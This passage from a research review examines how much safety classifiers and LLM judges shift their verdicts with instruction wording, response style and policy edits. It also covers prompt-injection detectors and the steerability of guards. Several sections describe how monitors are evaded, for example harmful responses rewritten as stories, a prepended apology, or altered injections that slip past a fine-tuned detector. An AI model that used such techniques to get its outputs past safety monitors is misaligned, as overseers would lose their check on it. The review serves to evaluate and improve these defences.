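| Claim by claim, neutral | 10.2% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| Whole response, persona | 12.9% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Whole response, neutral | 14.5% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

With DeepSeek V3, one of the six models, as the judge, the measured harm rate was 13.3% under the most lenient instruction and 37.5% under the strictest, a gap of 24.2 points. Most of that gap came from surface wording, since the rate still moved by up to 20.1 points among instructions with the same structure and framing. The published differences in wording look trivial. Wording 1 calls the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator", and Wording 3 calls it a "seasoned content safety specialist".

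Zhang ran each instruction once, at temperature 0, so the experiment did not directly measure run-to-run noise. But noise would raise some counts and lower others, whereas Wording 3 gave the highest rate in every row, by three to nine points. Claude's answers were unreadable in 4.6% of cases, too few to explain a twelve-point gap.

Across all pairs of instructions, mean kappa was 0.62. With about 12% of responses flagged, that corresponds to agreement on roughly 92% of all responses. Most verdicts stayed the same when the instructions were reworded, but those that changed tended to change in the same direction, which shifted the totals. When Zhang divided the twelve instructions among three judge models, mean kappa fell to 0.47. The drop can't be attributed to the change of model alone, because each instruction went to only one of the models.

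The swing was very uneven across types of harm:

| Category | Requests | Average harm rate | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| Other harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
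| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0 points |

Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so a swing of 39.6 points there moves the overall rate by 9.9 points. That is most of the 11.9-point gap between the highest and lowest averages in the first table. Even if every other category had swung in step, the rate on the remaining 300 requests would have moved by only about 3.5 points. (The category averages imply an overall harm rate of 9.4%, against 12.2% in the main results, so the two sets of figures may not cover quite the same verdicts.)

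Zhang attributes the copyright result to real ambiguity, such as whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The shared definition probably made this worse. "Actionable information" is a sensible test for a recipe or malware, but it is little help with song lyrics, where reproducing the text is itself the harm. Much of the headline result may therefore reflect a policy that didn't cover the case, like the undefined "Specialized Advice" in Anthropic's gold example.

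The results for the other categories are less reassuring than they look next to copyright. Claude flagged an average of 5.5% of the chemical and biological responses, so a swing of 4.3 percentage points could mean that one wording produced about twice as many flags as another. Harassment shows no swing, but it is a poor test of robustness because Claude flagged none of those responses under any wording.

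Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording is right. Wording 3 may catch harm that the others miss, or it may raise false alarms. The experiment does show that a benchmark result is hard to interpret without knowing the exact instruction used. On average, switching from one instruction to another reversed the order of roughly one pair of models in fifteen. DeepSeek ranked as the least safe model under all twelve instructions, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which have similar harm rates, changed places in 84% of Zhang's resampled datasets.

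### People and models given the same paraphrases

People also react to the wording of instructions, and Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to measure whether models react more. They took the instructions that researchers use to have models grade answers, asked Claude 3 Opus for four paraphrases of each, and had people check that the task stayed the same. In one paraphrase, the question of whether a response is "understandable" became whether it is clear and easy to comprehend. Five models then graded the same items under all five wordings. The tasks concern the quality of dialogues, answers and summaries, not safety.

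For the human baseline, ten experienced annotators rated 650 items under the same paraphrases, with at least three annotators per item. For the models' baseline, the team ran each model five times on 100 items with the instruction unchanged.

| Raters | What varied | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| People | The person and the wording | 0.80 |
| Models, temperature near 0 | Nothing | 0.89 |
| Models, temperature 0.7 | The random draw | 0.39 |
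| Models, temperature near 0 | The wording | 0.40 or 0.24 |

The last row has two figures because the values in the paper's results table average 0.40 but its text gives 0.24, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either would be a steep fall from 0.89. According to Subasic and colleagues, two earlier studies of human annotators found that rewording the guidelines lowered agreement by only about 0.09 and 0.11.

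The human and model figures measure different things, however. The human kappa compares different people, so it includes their differences in severity as well as any effect of the wording, while the model kappa compares one model with itself. People therefore appear to have agreed more than the models despite having more reasons to disagree. But the team says it "normalized" the human figures to run from 0 to 1 and doesn't give the method. If it rescaled them from the usual range of −1 to 1, then 0.80 would be an ordinary kappa of 0.60, which is still higher than the models' figure, but by much less.

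Rerunning the same prompt at temperature 0.7 lowered agreement about as much as rewording it did at a temperature near 0. A rewording experiment at 0.7 therefore shows little about the effect of rewording unless it also reruns the unchanged prompt as a control.

Agreement depended heavily on the task and also varied by model. Averaged over the five models, it was 0.69 for judging whether the evidence supported an answer and 0.28 for rating overall quality on a ten-point scale. For judging whether an answer was correct, it was 0.85 with gpt-oss-120b and 0.20 with Qwen3-VL. Given the difference between tasks, rewording should affect policies with concrete criteria less than ones that ask for a general impression of harm, which fits Zhang's copyright result.

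The results for yes-or-no tasks are the most relevant to a safety verdict and the hardest to interpret. Subasic and colleagues call these tasks stable because the original instruction matched the majority of the five wordings on 94.7% of items. But they also report a kappa of 0.21, with identical judgements on 32% of items. If that means all five wordings agreed on 32%, then the average wording departed from the majority on at least 14% of items, compared with 5.3% for the original. The original instruction could be much better than its paraphrases, but the team found elsewhere that originals had no such advantage.

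The team coded the instructions for six features, including the judge's role, the grammar of the command and the layout of the criteria, and none consistently led to higher agreement. Agreement was also no higher between wordings that were closer in meaning, by an automatic measure. A developer therefore can't tell from reading two instructions whether they will produce the same verdicts, and has to run them to find out.

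### Testing an instruction before use

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, turned that check into a routine. Their Prompt Stability Score is Krippendorff's alpha calculated on a model's annotations. To measure stability within a prompt, the researcher runs one instruction repeatedly and treats each run as a rater. To measure stability between prompts, the researcher has a separate model paraphrase the instruction and treats each version as a rater. The part of the instruction that sets the answer format stays the same throughout.

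The paraphrasing model has its own temperature. At low settings it makes small changes like those a colleague might suggest, so a low stability score means that the classification depends on incidental wording. Disagreement is expected and harmless at high settings, because the paraphrases lose their meaning. Barrie and colleagues use 0.8 as a rough guide to good stability, borrowed from research with human coders.

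The main test of the method used GPT-3.5 on twelve political science classification tasks, none of them about safety. Results for most tasks were repeatable when the instruction stayed fixed. For several tasks, such as identifying a tweet's stance on Donald Trump or the tone of a news article, scores dropped below 0.8 or fluctuated widely even with close paraphrases of the instruction. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and in a smaller comparison GPT-4o was clearly more stable than an open model with eight billion parameters.

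Some of the instability came from malformed output. In one task, GPT-3.5 had to sort survey answers by the political issue they named, and it often failed to return a valid code. After the researchers removed the malformed answers, agreement became high and nearly flat. In another task, it had to guess a person's vote from a profile without any political information. Removing malformed answers made little difference in that task because the profiles didn't contain enough information. A safety team that finds its classifier unstable should first check the output format, which is much easier to fix than the policy.

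The full tests cost about $158, and a sample of 2% of the items showed the main trends for most tasks. The 0.8 guide needs care with safety data because alpha has the same prevalence problem as kappa. A developer who tests an instruction on ordinary traffic could therefore reject it even though the wording rarely matters. A test set with plenty of harmful items avoids this, and comparing the share flagged under each wording would reveal a shift in strictness like the one Zhang's Wording 3 caused.

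### Combining several wordings

A developer can reduce the effect of an arbitrary choice of wording by averaging the verdicts from several wordings, just as averaging reduces other errors in generalizability theory. The twelve averages in Zhang's experiment have a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The mean of five wordings drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones would have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points.

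Averaging makes results more reproducible, but whether it also makes them more accurate depends on the labels. Subasic and colleagues tested this on three datasets with public human scores. The table gives the correlation between the models' scores and the human ones.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single wording | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Most common score of five | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
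| Average of five | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Score given by more than half, other items dropped | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Score given by more than half, otherwise the average | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The team recommends keeping only scores that more than half of the wordings share, which gives the highest correlations. But this rule drops every item without a consensus, about 41% of items on the graded tasks. Those are probably the hard ones, and skipping hard items makes any method look better. When the team filled the gaps with averages, the result was worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Plain averaging covers all items and gains roughly 0.05 to 0.10 over the best single wording.

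Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that repeated judging, rather than varied wording, could account for part of even that gain, and they didn't compare five wordings with five runs of one wording. They did find that varying the prompt gave more reliable results than varying the model.

Five wordings of a yes-or-no safety question always produce a majority verdict, so no message has to be dropped for lack of one. A message that all five wordings flag is still a clearer case than one that splits them three to two, and a developer could send the split cases to a reviewer. None of these studies tested how many of a safety classifier's errors this would catch.

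Using five wordings also costs five times as much as using one. To save money, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first score would match the consensus, and asked for more scores only when it predicted a mismatch. They estimate that this takes about two calls per item. But their formula assumes that the first score always matches, and on graded tasks it matched for only 44% of items. At that match rate and the small classifier's published error rates, the average is about three calls per item.

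Averaging across wordings cannot correct an error they all share, such as a missing exception. The combined strictness is also just the average strictness of the wordings someone happened to write. A developer with a few hundred labelled items can measure misses and false alarms on them, then use the results to choose a wording or set a threshold.

### Restyled responses

Developers can freeze an instruction, but not the style of the text that a classifier will read. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. The rewriting model had to keep the meaning and the key information. A person then relabelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels on 99% to 100% of them. Four fine-tuned guards did much less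 well on the stories:

| Guard model | Misses, original | Misses, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Rewriting messages as fiction made the top three guards more lenient and Llama Guard 3 slightly stricter. The top three had more misses and fewer false alarms, which looks more like a change in strictness than general confusion. Lowering the threshold for stories would recover some of the misses, but the developer would first need to know which messages were stories. Bullet points slightly improved every guard's accuracy. The news style made little difference except to HarmBench-Llama, whose miss rate doubled to 24%.

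With only 50 harmful responses, some of these changes could be due to chance. WildGuard's rise from 2% to 12% means six misses instead of one. Even if no verdict changed from a miss to a correct detection, an exact test gives p = 0.06. HarmBench-Llama went from six misses to eighteen, which is hard to attribute to chance however the individual verdicts changed.

Eiras and colleagues report only the totals, which can hide changes that cancel out. Those changes still matter, because a user who tries several phrasings needs only one to get through. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which studies classifiers that see retrieved documents alongside a message, uses a better method, counting flips that correct an error separately from flips that create one.

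Deliberate attacks can do far more damage than an innocent change of style, to fine-tuned guards and general-purpose evaluators alike.

### Flip rates by confidence

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how often ordinary paraphrases flip a guard's verdict. Six guards scored responses from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. A small Qwen model wrote paraphrases of each response and discarded those it judged to have changed the meaning. A response counted as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite verdict. The columns group responses by the probability of being safe that the guard originally gave them.

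| Guard model | Flipped, originally below 25% safe | Flipped, in between | Flipped, originally above 75% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

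Confident "unsafe" verdicts flipped about half the time, while confident "safe" ones almost never did. There are several reasons to discount this result, which would otherwise be alarming for a safety monitor because the unsafe verdicts are the ones that matter.

The groups of unsafe and uncertain responses were probably tiny. A flip rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 confidently safe responses, while five flips in six responses would give 83.3%. Pinneri and Louizos weight the three groups equally in their average flip rates, such as 44.5% for the larger Llama Guard 3, so the rate over all responses must have been far lower.

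Counting a response as flipped if any paraphrase changes its verdict also makes the flip rate grow with the number of paraphrases. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of responses would count as flipped. This is the right measure for a determined user with ten attempts, but it overstates how often one ordinary rewording changes a verdict.

Selection may explain part of the asymmetry. When nearly all responses get a safe score, the few that get an unsafe one will include some that the guard scored oddly because of a particular phrase. Their paraphrases will tend to get more typical scores, which changes the verdict to safe. The small Qwen model may also have softened toxic sentences when rewriting them, and since the same model checked the meaning, the check could have missed those changes. In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, a person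 checked the meaning.

### Training a guard to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos then used the paraphrases for training. Their method, which needs no new labels, computes one target score for each set of paraphrases and fine-tunes the guard to score every paraphrase closer to that target. They chose the target according to how the scores in each set were spread, leaning towards the less safe scores when a few paraphrases scored as unusually safe. Using the average score as the target also made guards more consistent, but it did so by making them call almost everything safe, and accuracy fell.

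The larger Llama Guard 3's average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Expected calibration error (ECE) also fell, by up to 40%. A guard that gives confident but contradictory scores to two versions of one sentence must be badly wrong about one of them, so it makes sense for consistency and calibration to improve together. Improving calibration, however, only partly improves consistency. Temperature scaling brings paraphrases' scores closer together, but it never changes a verdict, so it can't prevent a flip.

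The improvement carried over only partly to styles that the training hadn't included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Llama Guard 3 flipped less often on responses it had first called unsafe (down from 58% to 37% after training), but more often on those it had confidently called safe (up from 6.5% to 10.0%). The larger Granite Guardian also flipped more often on responses it had confidently called safe (up from 18.9% to 26.9%). Nearly all ordinary traffic is safe, so on unusual styles this training could add more false alarms than it prevents.

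### General-purpose judges and the style of an answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, on a related task. The models read two responses to a prompt and decided which was safer, or called a tie. The researchers then changed the responses or their order in ways that should not affect safety. They reworded responses at greater length, put an apology in front, added a false source, appended an offer of further help, or swapped the order of the pair.

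In one test, a judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. Adding an apology to the start of the copy had by far the largest effect. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net win rate of 97%, even though the harmful content was the same. Refusals usually begin with an apology, so the models had presumably learned to associate apologies with refusals. Command R preferred the version without the apology, by a net 49%.

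Comparing identical texts exaggerates the effect, because any slight preference decides every pair. When the two responses came from different models, adding an apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points, and longer wording with the same meaning changed it by at most 2. The order of the two responses had the largest effect, shifting win rates by up to 29 points, but order doesn't affect a classifier that reads one message at a time. The apology matters for an output guard, because a chatbot may apologise and then comply.

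Agreement with people did not predict robustness. Larger models matched human preferences more often than smaller ones but were not consistently less sensitive to these changes. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also had panels of models vote. The best panel had three members, chosen because they were reliable overall and two of them had opposite order biases. It was much steadier than the typical single judge but still favoured apologies.

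A more recent judge did better at an easier task. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether models had given harmful help in response to requests written in several forms, some of them in Chinese. Its agreement with human labellers was stable across the forms. GPT-4o independently rated 250 of the same responses and agreed with Claude on 95% of them (kappa 0.67). The two models flagged 21 and 19 responses, which suggests they were similarly strict. Because each form of a request drew its own response, the study doesn't show how Claude would judge two versions of the same response.

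### Rewording compared with a placebo

Most of these experiments lack a control for run-to-run noise. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) includes one. Its main measure, fixed before the experiment, was the rate at which six kinds of English rewording flipped the verdicts of classifiers that monitor AI agents, minus the flip rate in a placebo condition. The difference was at most 1.4 percentage points for any classifier. The classifiers included the dedicated guard TS-Guard and general-purpose models such as Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-120b.

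This is the strongest evidence against the view that wording makes safety classifiers unreliable, and it covers both designs. But the figure is an average over all the rewordings, and some had larger effects on false alarms. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered the false-alarm rate by 4.8 points for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and 2.8 for TS-Guard, but raised it by 3.0 for Qwen 3.5 9B. Recall on harmful items changed much less, and the only drop was 1.3 points, for gpt-oss-120b with terse phrasing.

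These results may differ from the story results because a polite request is still recognisably a request, while a story changes the genre and surrounds the harmful content with description. The placebo also removes noise that is counted as sensitivity in the other experiments. A 4.8-point change in false alarms is still large for a monitor that is allowed to flag only one harmless message in a hundred, so developers still need to check particular styles even when the average effect is small.

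### When the content changes too

Attackers change the content of their attacks as well as the wording. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in text that a model will read, such as an email, to divert the model from its task. Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *PromptSleuth*, fine-tuned Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small detector from Meta, on a set of known injections. The detector missed 59% of the attacks in that set before fine-tuning and classified the whole set correctly afterwards. They then altered the content of 100 attacks while keeping the structure of the task, and the fine-tuned detector missed 85 of them.

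A perfect score on familiar attacks therefore did not predict how well the detector would handle altered ones. The altered attacks differed in content as well as phrasing, so the experiment shows overfitting to known examples more than sensitivity to paraphrase. It doesn't show that fine-tuning made the detector worse on new attacks, because the team didn't run the original detector on the altered set.

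The same study compared another fine-tuned detector, DataSentinel, with a prompted one. DataSentinel made no errors on its own benchmark but missed 67% of attacks on a broader one. In the prompted system, a general-purpose model summarises the tasks in a message and checks whether each belongs to the job the developer assigned. With GPT-5-mini, this system missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks on the broader benchmark and had an equally low false-alarm rate. With GPT-4.1-mini, the miss rate stayed that low, but the false-alarm rate rose to 14.5%.

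Wang and colleagues built both the prompted system and the broader benchmark, which probably favours their approach. The system's lead was smaller but still large on AgentDojo, a benchmark from another team, where the GPT-5-mini version missed 3.4% of attacks and DataSentinel missed 49%. The lead depends on the instruction making the assigned job clear. The system had trouble when an attack asked for the same kind of task as the user did, such as booking the most expensive hotel instead of the cheapest.

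## Experiments that change the safety policy

A classifier that ignores its policy would pass every test of robustness to rewording that policy, so researchers have to change the policy's meaning to test whether a classifier follows it. Steerability is the extent to which the verdicts that should change after such an edit do change.

Ordinary benchmarks can't measure steerability. If the labels match those a model would give without any definitions, it will score well whether or not it uses the definitions in its prompt. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) makes the same point about text annotation in general. Because definitions, familiar label names and worked examples usually point to the same answer, accuracy doesn't show which of them the model relied on.

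### Context sensitivity and steerability

Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges. Ten are general-purpose models, and three are trained for safety: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The team assumes that a judge works out what a message is about and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that reading. An explanation of an unfamiliar term should change the reading, while a new policy should change only how the judge applies it. The team measures each effect as a flip rate over N messages:

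context sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + cᵢ, s) ≠ f(xᵢ, s) ]

steerability = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ, s′) ≠ f(xᵢ, s) ]

Here f is the judge's verdict, xᵢ the message, cᵢ the added explanation, s the original policy and s′ the altered one. The bracket equals 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. The flip rate doesn't show whether a changed verdict is correct, so the team also reports accuracy.

The judges did use explanations of unfamiliar terms. One dataset has 194 English requests that depend on slang or events from after July 2024, such as "learn Chinese", a taunt for a struggling athlete who may end up playing in China. Explaining the terms raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06, while explanations taken from other messages made no notable difference. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms did not consistently help, probably because the judges could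 already interpret most of them. Verdicts also changed more often on messages containing rare words.

### Verdicts under altered policies

The original policy flags severe content on five topics: misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. It classifies neutral information about most of them as safe. Deleting the policy from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, so the judges' own standards must have been close to the policy.

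The team then wrote two altered policies. Under the mixed policy, everything about self-harm counts as safe and everything about sex counts as unsafe. Under the strict policy, any mention of the five topics counts as unsafe, even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" On the multilingual requests, these policies should have changed more than 15% of verdicts on average, but the judges changed about 5%.

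Next, the team disguised the task by having the judges sort messages into categories 1 and 2, which had the same definitions as before but didn't mention safety. This more than doubled steerability. The table gives balanced accuracy on the multilingual data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe items caught and the share of safe items passed, so guessing would score 50%.

| Items and policy | Labels "unsafe" and "safe" | Labels 1 and 2 |
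|---|---|---|
| Requests, original policy | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Requests, mixed policy | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Requests, strict policy | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Responses, original policy | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Responses, mixed policy | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Responses, strict policy | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Under the mixed policy, neutral labels recovered all the accuracy lost on requests. Under the strict policy, they barely helped on requests, and the judges still did no better than chance on responses. Across all the team's datasets, neutral labels gave higher accuracy in eight of ten comparisons with an altered policy.

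The gap between 5% and 15% is only a rough measure of how often the judges failed to apply the strict policy. Many of the safe requests closely resemble unsafe ones, and the judges made a lot of mistakes under the original policy. If they had already wrongly flagged a third of the messages that the strict policy newly forbids, applying it perfectly would have required changing only 10% of verdicts. On the other hand, some of the 5% must be run-to-run noise, which can reach several per cent even at temperature 0.

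### A ban on ball sports

Alloula and colleagues checked whether the judges could follow an unfamiliar policy at all by giving them an absurd one, under which only mentions of ball sports are unsafe. Most judges correctly classified more than 95% of 240 conversations about ball sports, other sports and subjects such as black holes. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse.

The team then applied the sports policy to the multilingual requests. None of them mentions sport, so all of them are safe under that policy, even those that would normally be considered dangerous. Most judges correctly marked them all safe. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, wrongly flagged between 15% and 45%, and Nemotron also flagged more than 15%. gpt-oss-safeguard, the only judge trained to apply whatever policy it receives, was not among those that failed.

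A platform might prefer some of these failures. If an attacker or a careless colleague replaced its safety policy with a rule about football, a judge that still flagged child abuse would be useful. But a judge that flags content its policy allows is a problem for a medical service that has good reason to permit frank discussion of self-harm.

Judges that adapted well to one altered policy tended to adapt well to the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability had no significant correlation with accuracy, so a developer can't use a benchmark score to pick a steerable judge.

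### Strong priors and other explanations

Alloula and colleagues attribute the results to strong priors, meaning beliefs about harm that a model acquires in training. They treat a verdict as an implicit Bayesian update, in which the policy text shifts the model's initial probability that, say, a sexual message is unsafe. If that probability starts very close to 1, the text may not bring it below one half. Ball sports and the label "1" have no such associations, so in those cases the policy text determines the verdict.

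This fits most of the findings, but the experiment with neutral labels changed more than the labels. The disguised prompt states under each topic which content belongs in which category, while the safety prompt describes high and low severity and leaves the judge to convert severity into a verdict. The team didn't try the clearer layout with the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so part of the gain may come from the layout.

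Neutral labels don't always help. In *Codebook LLMs* (2024), two small models coded political events less accurately when labels such as LABEL_1 replaced the usual category names. This is compatible with the priors account, since a familiar name should help when it matches the definition and hurt when it conflicts with it. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) warns that its own label-replacement tests don't isolate the effect of familiar meanings, because the original names still appear elsewhere in the prompt. The same caution applies here, since the disguised prompt still names topics such as "sexual content".

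The judges also had to answer without giving an explanation, which may have made them rely more on their priors. Li and colleagues took conversations that violated a policy and removed only the violated rule, so that the right verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" 64% of the time when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned first. Because a little reasoning weakens the prior, it is less of an obstacle than the 5% figure suggests, though reasoning takes time and, as the calibration studies found, makes the confidence scores less useful.

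A model can also fail because a policy is hard to work through, even when it has no priors about the content. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) rewrote safety policies around invented concepts on which no model could have an opinion. These policies averaged 33 rules, with exceptions and conditions, and were the hardest in the benchmark, even for GPT-5.5. If priors were the only problem, they should have been easy to follow, like the ban on ball sports.

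### Strict and lenient policies

The main evidence that safety judges respond to changes in policy comes from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). Judges assessed records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and a lenient one covering the same risks. The lenient version replaced "must not" with "should avoid" and "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes across five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe.

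The policy clearly affected the judges' verdicts, but the direction of the changes doesn't prove that the judges applied it correctly. The team drew half of its main sample from items that human annotators label differently under strict and lenient standards. If the 200 items in this test had the same mix, about half of the verdicts should have changed. DeepSeek V3.2 changed 70.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32%, so DeepSeek would have changed too many and Claude too few.

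Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed for every rewrite. Moving the exceptions to the front changed 6% to 9% of verdicts beyond run-to-run noise for three of the four smaller judges. For the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, no equivalent rewrite changed verdicts beyond that noise. For every judge, the real policy change had at least three times the effect of any equivalent rewrite, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless edits with comparable strength.

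### Sensitive to phrasing but not to policy

A trivial rewording can change a judge's verdicts even when a new rule does not, because the rewording only has to flip borderline messages, while the rule may have to flip messages that the judge confidently labels unsafe. For example, a borderline joke might have a logit gap of 0.5 in favour of "unsafe", and a plain request for self-harm methods a gap of 8. A rewording that lowers every gap by 1 flips the verdict on the joke. A new policy that permits self-harm content might lower the request's gap by 5, to 3. This is five times the effect of the rewording, but p(unsafe) only falls from 0.9997 to 0.95, so the verdict stays the same.

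This would also explain why Weng and colleagues saw so many changes and Alloula and colleagues so few. A general loosening changes verdicts on borderline cases, and Weng and colleagues had chosen many of those. Under the mixed policy, a judge has to reverse its verdicts on topics where its training left little doubt. Neither team published the underlying scores, which would show whether the policy changed the scores in cases where the verdict stayed the same.

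The contrast also comes partly from comparing different studies. When Alloula and colleagues gave their own judges three paraphrases of the prompt, most judges' accuracy hardly changed, although accuracy can stay the same if as many verdicts change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

### Writing a new policy for a prompted model

The main argument for prompting is that developers can change the policy by rewriting the prompt. These experiments support that argument for rules on which training gave the model no strong leaning, such as Anthropic's definition of financial advice, and for making a policy generally stricter or more lenient. They count against it when the new policy contradicts the model's safety training. If a developer permits something the model was trained to treat as dangerous, or forbids something it was trained to treat as harmless information, the classifier may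 apply the standards of the company that trained the model instead of the developer's.

Overall accuracy can hide a classifier's failure to follow a policy change. Suppose a new policy changes the right answer on 150 of 1,000 test messages, and the classifier changes its verdict on only 50 of them but gets everything else right. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy on the 150 affected messages is 33%. On live traffic, where perhaps one message in a hundred is affected, overall accuracy would be above 99%. A developer should therefore collect messages on which the old and new policies disagree and score those separately. A few dozen would be enough to reveal a failure this large.

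Newer models may do better, since most of the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. Definitions have some influence even on older models. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that deliberately wrong definitions lowered accuracy on several tasks, including hate speech.

### Training on contradictory policies

Guard models trained on one policy have a worse version of the problem. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an image classifier fine-tuned on the policy at one extreme of a five-level scale labeled everything safe and scored zero under the other four. If a guard outputs a numerical score, users can at least adjust its threshold, as in *FlexGuard* (2026). But this only makes the guard stricter or more lenient overall, so it can't make the guard permit talk of self-harm while banning talk of sex.

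*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner et al., 2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on policies that contradict one another. Each type of harm had a moderate policy and four stricter or more lenient versions. Some also had versions with small edits, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. The same message appeared in the training data with different labels under different policies, so the model couldn't do well by learning a fixed idea of harm.

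The method requires policies with a single right answer for each message. To get them, the team had Claude 3 Opus reword each draft policy, labelled the same messages under both wordings with a tool based on GPT-4, and reviewed the mismatches by hand. They revised each draft until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

CoPE and GPT-4o both scored an F1 of 88% on self-harm, and CoPE scored higher on hate speech (91% to 87%) and harassment (73% to 30%). These internal tests used unseen variants of the training policies, so CoPE had the advantage of having been trained on the team's format and way of interpreting rules. On a public hate speech dataset, both scored 84%. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't report how often CoPE's label for the same message changes when the policy changes, which would test steerability directly.

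In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) used many more policies, about 40,000, built from 5,000 rules such as "Do not give discounts". They tested their models on 543 conversations with rules that were not in the training data. DynaGuard-8B had an F1 of 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for a prompted GPT-4o-mini and 13.1% for Llama Guard 3. In a separate experiment, the variety of policies mattered far more than fine-tuning itself. Training Qwen3-4B on conventional safety data raised its F1 on this test from 26.7% to 33.3%, while the same amount of training on varied policies raised it to 75.4%.

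A high F1 still doesn't prove that a model bases its verdicts on the policy. When Li and colleagues removed the violated rule, DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" only 36% of the time, far less than the untrained Qwen3-4B. It had apparently learned what violations usually look like and flagged them even without a rule against them. However, the test favours models that lean towards "safe", as Qwen3-4B probably does. Li and colleagues trained their own guard with a varied policy list in every example, but it scored 72.2% on a test that included removed and reordered rules, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

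### One image under opposite policies

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested steerability more directly, with images. They judged 265 images under an average of 7.55 policies each, and nearly every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. Under their policy shift score, a model gets credit only when it correctly handles a change of policy on the same image.

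They also trained a guard on matched pairs, in which one policy blocks an image and another permits it. Besides the usual loss, the training used a penalty

L = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)])

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is a required margin. The penalty disappears only when the image scores at least m higher under the blocking policy, which a model that ignores the policy can't achieve. The table gives results on policies held out from training.

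| Model | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 78.3% | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9% | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 68.9% | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 53.5% | 11.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 50.7% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 50.7% | 0.0 |

PolicyShiftGuard-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the training raised that model's policy shift score from zero to the highest. Gemini was still right more often overall. The held-out policies follow the training policies' scheme of topics and settings, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle a policy that someone writes from scratch.

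### Long policies

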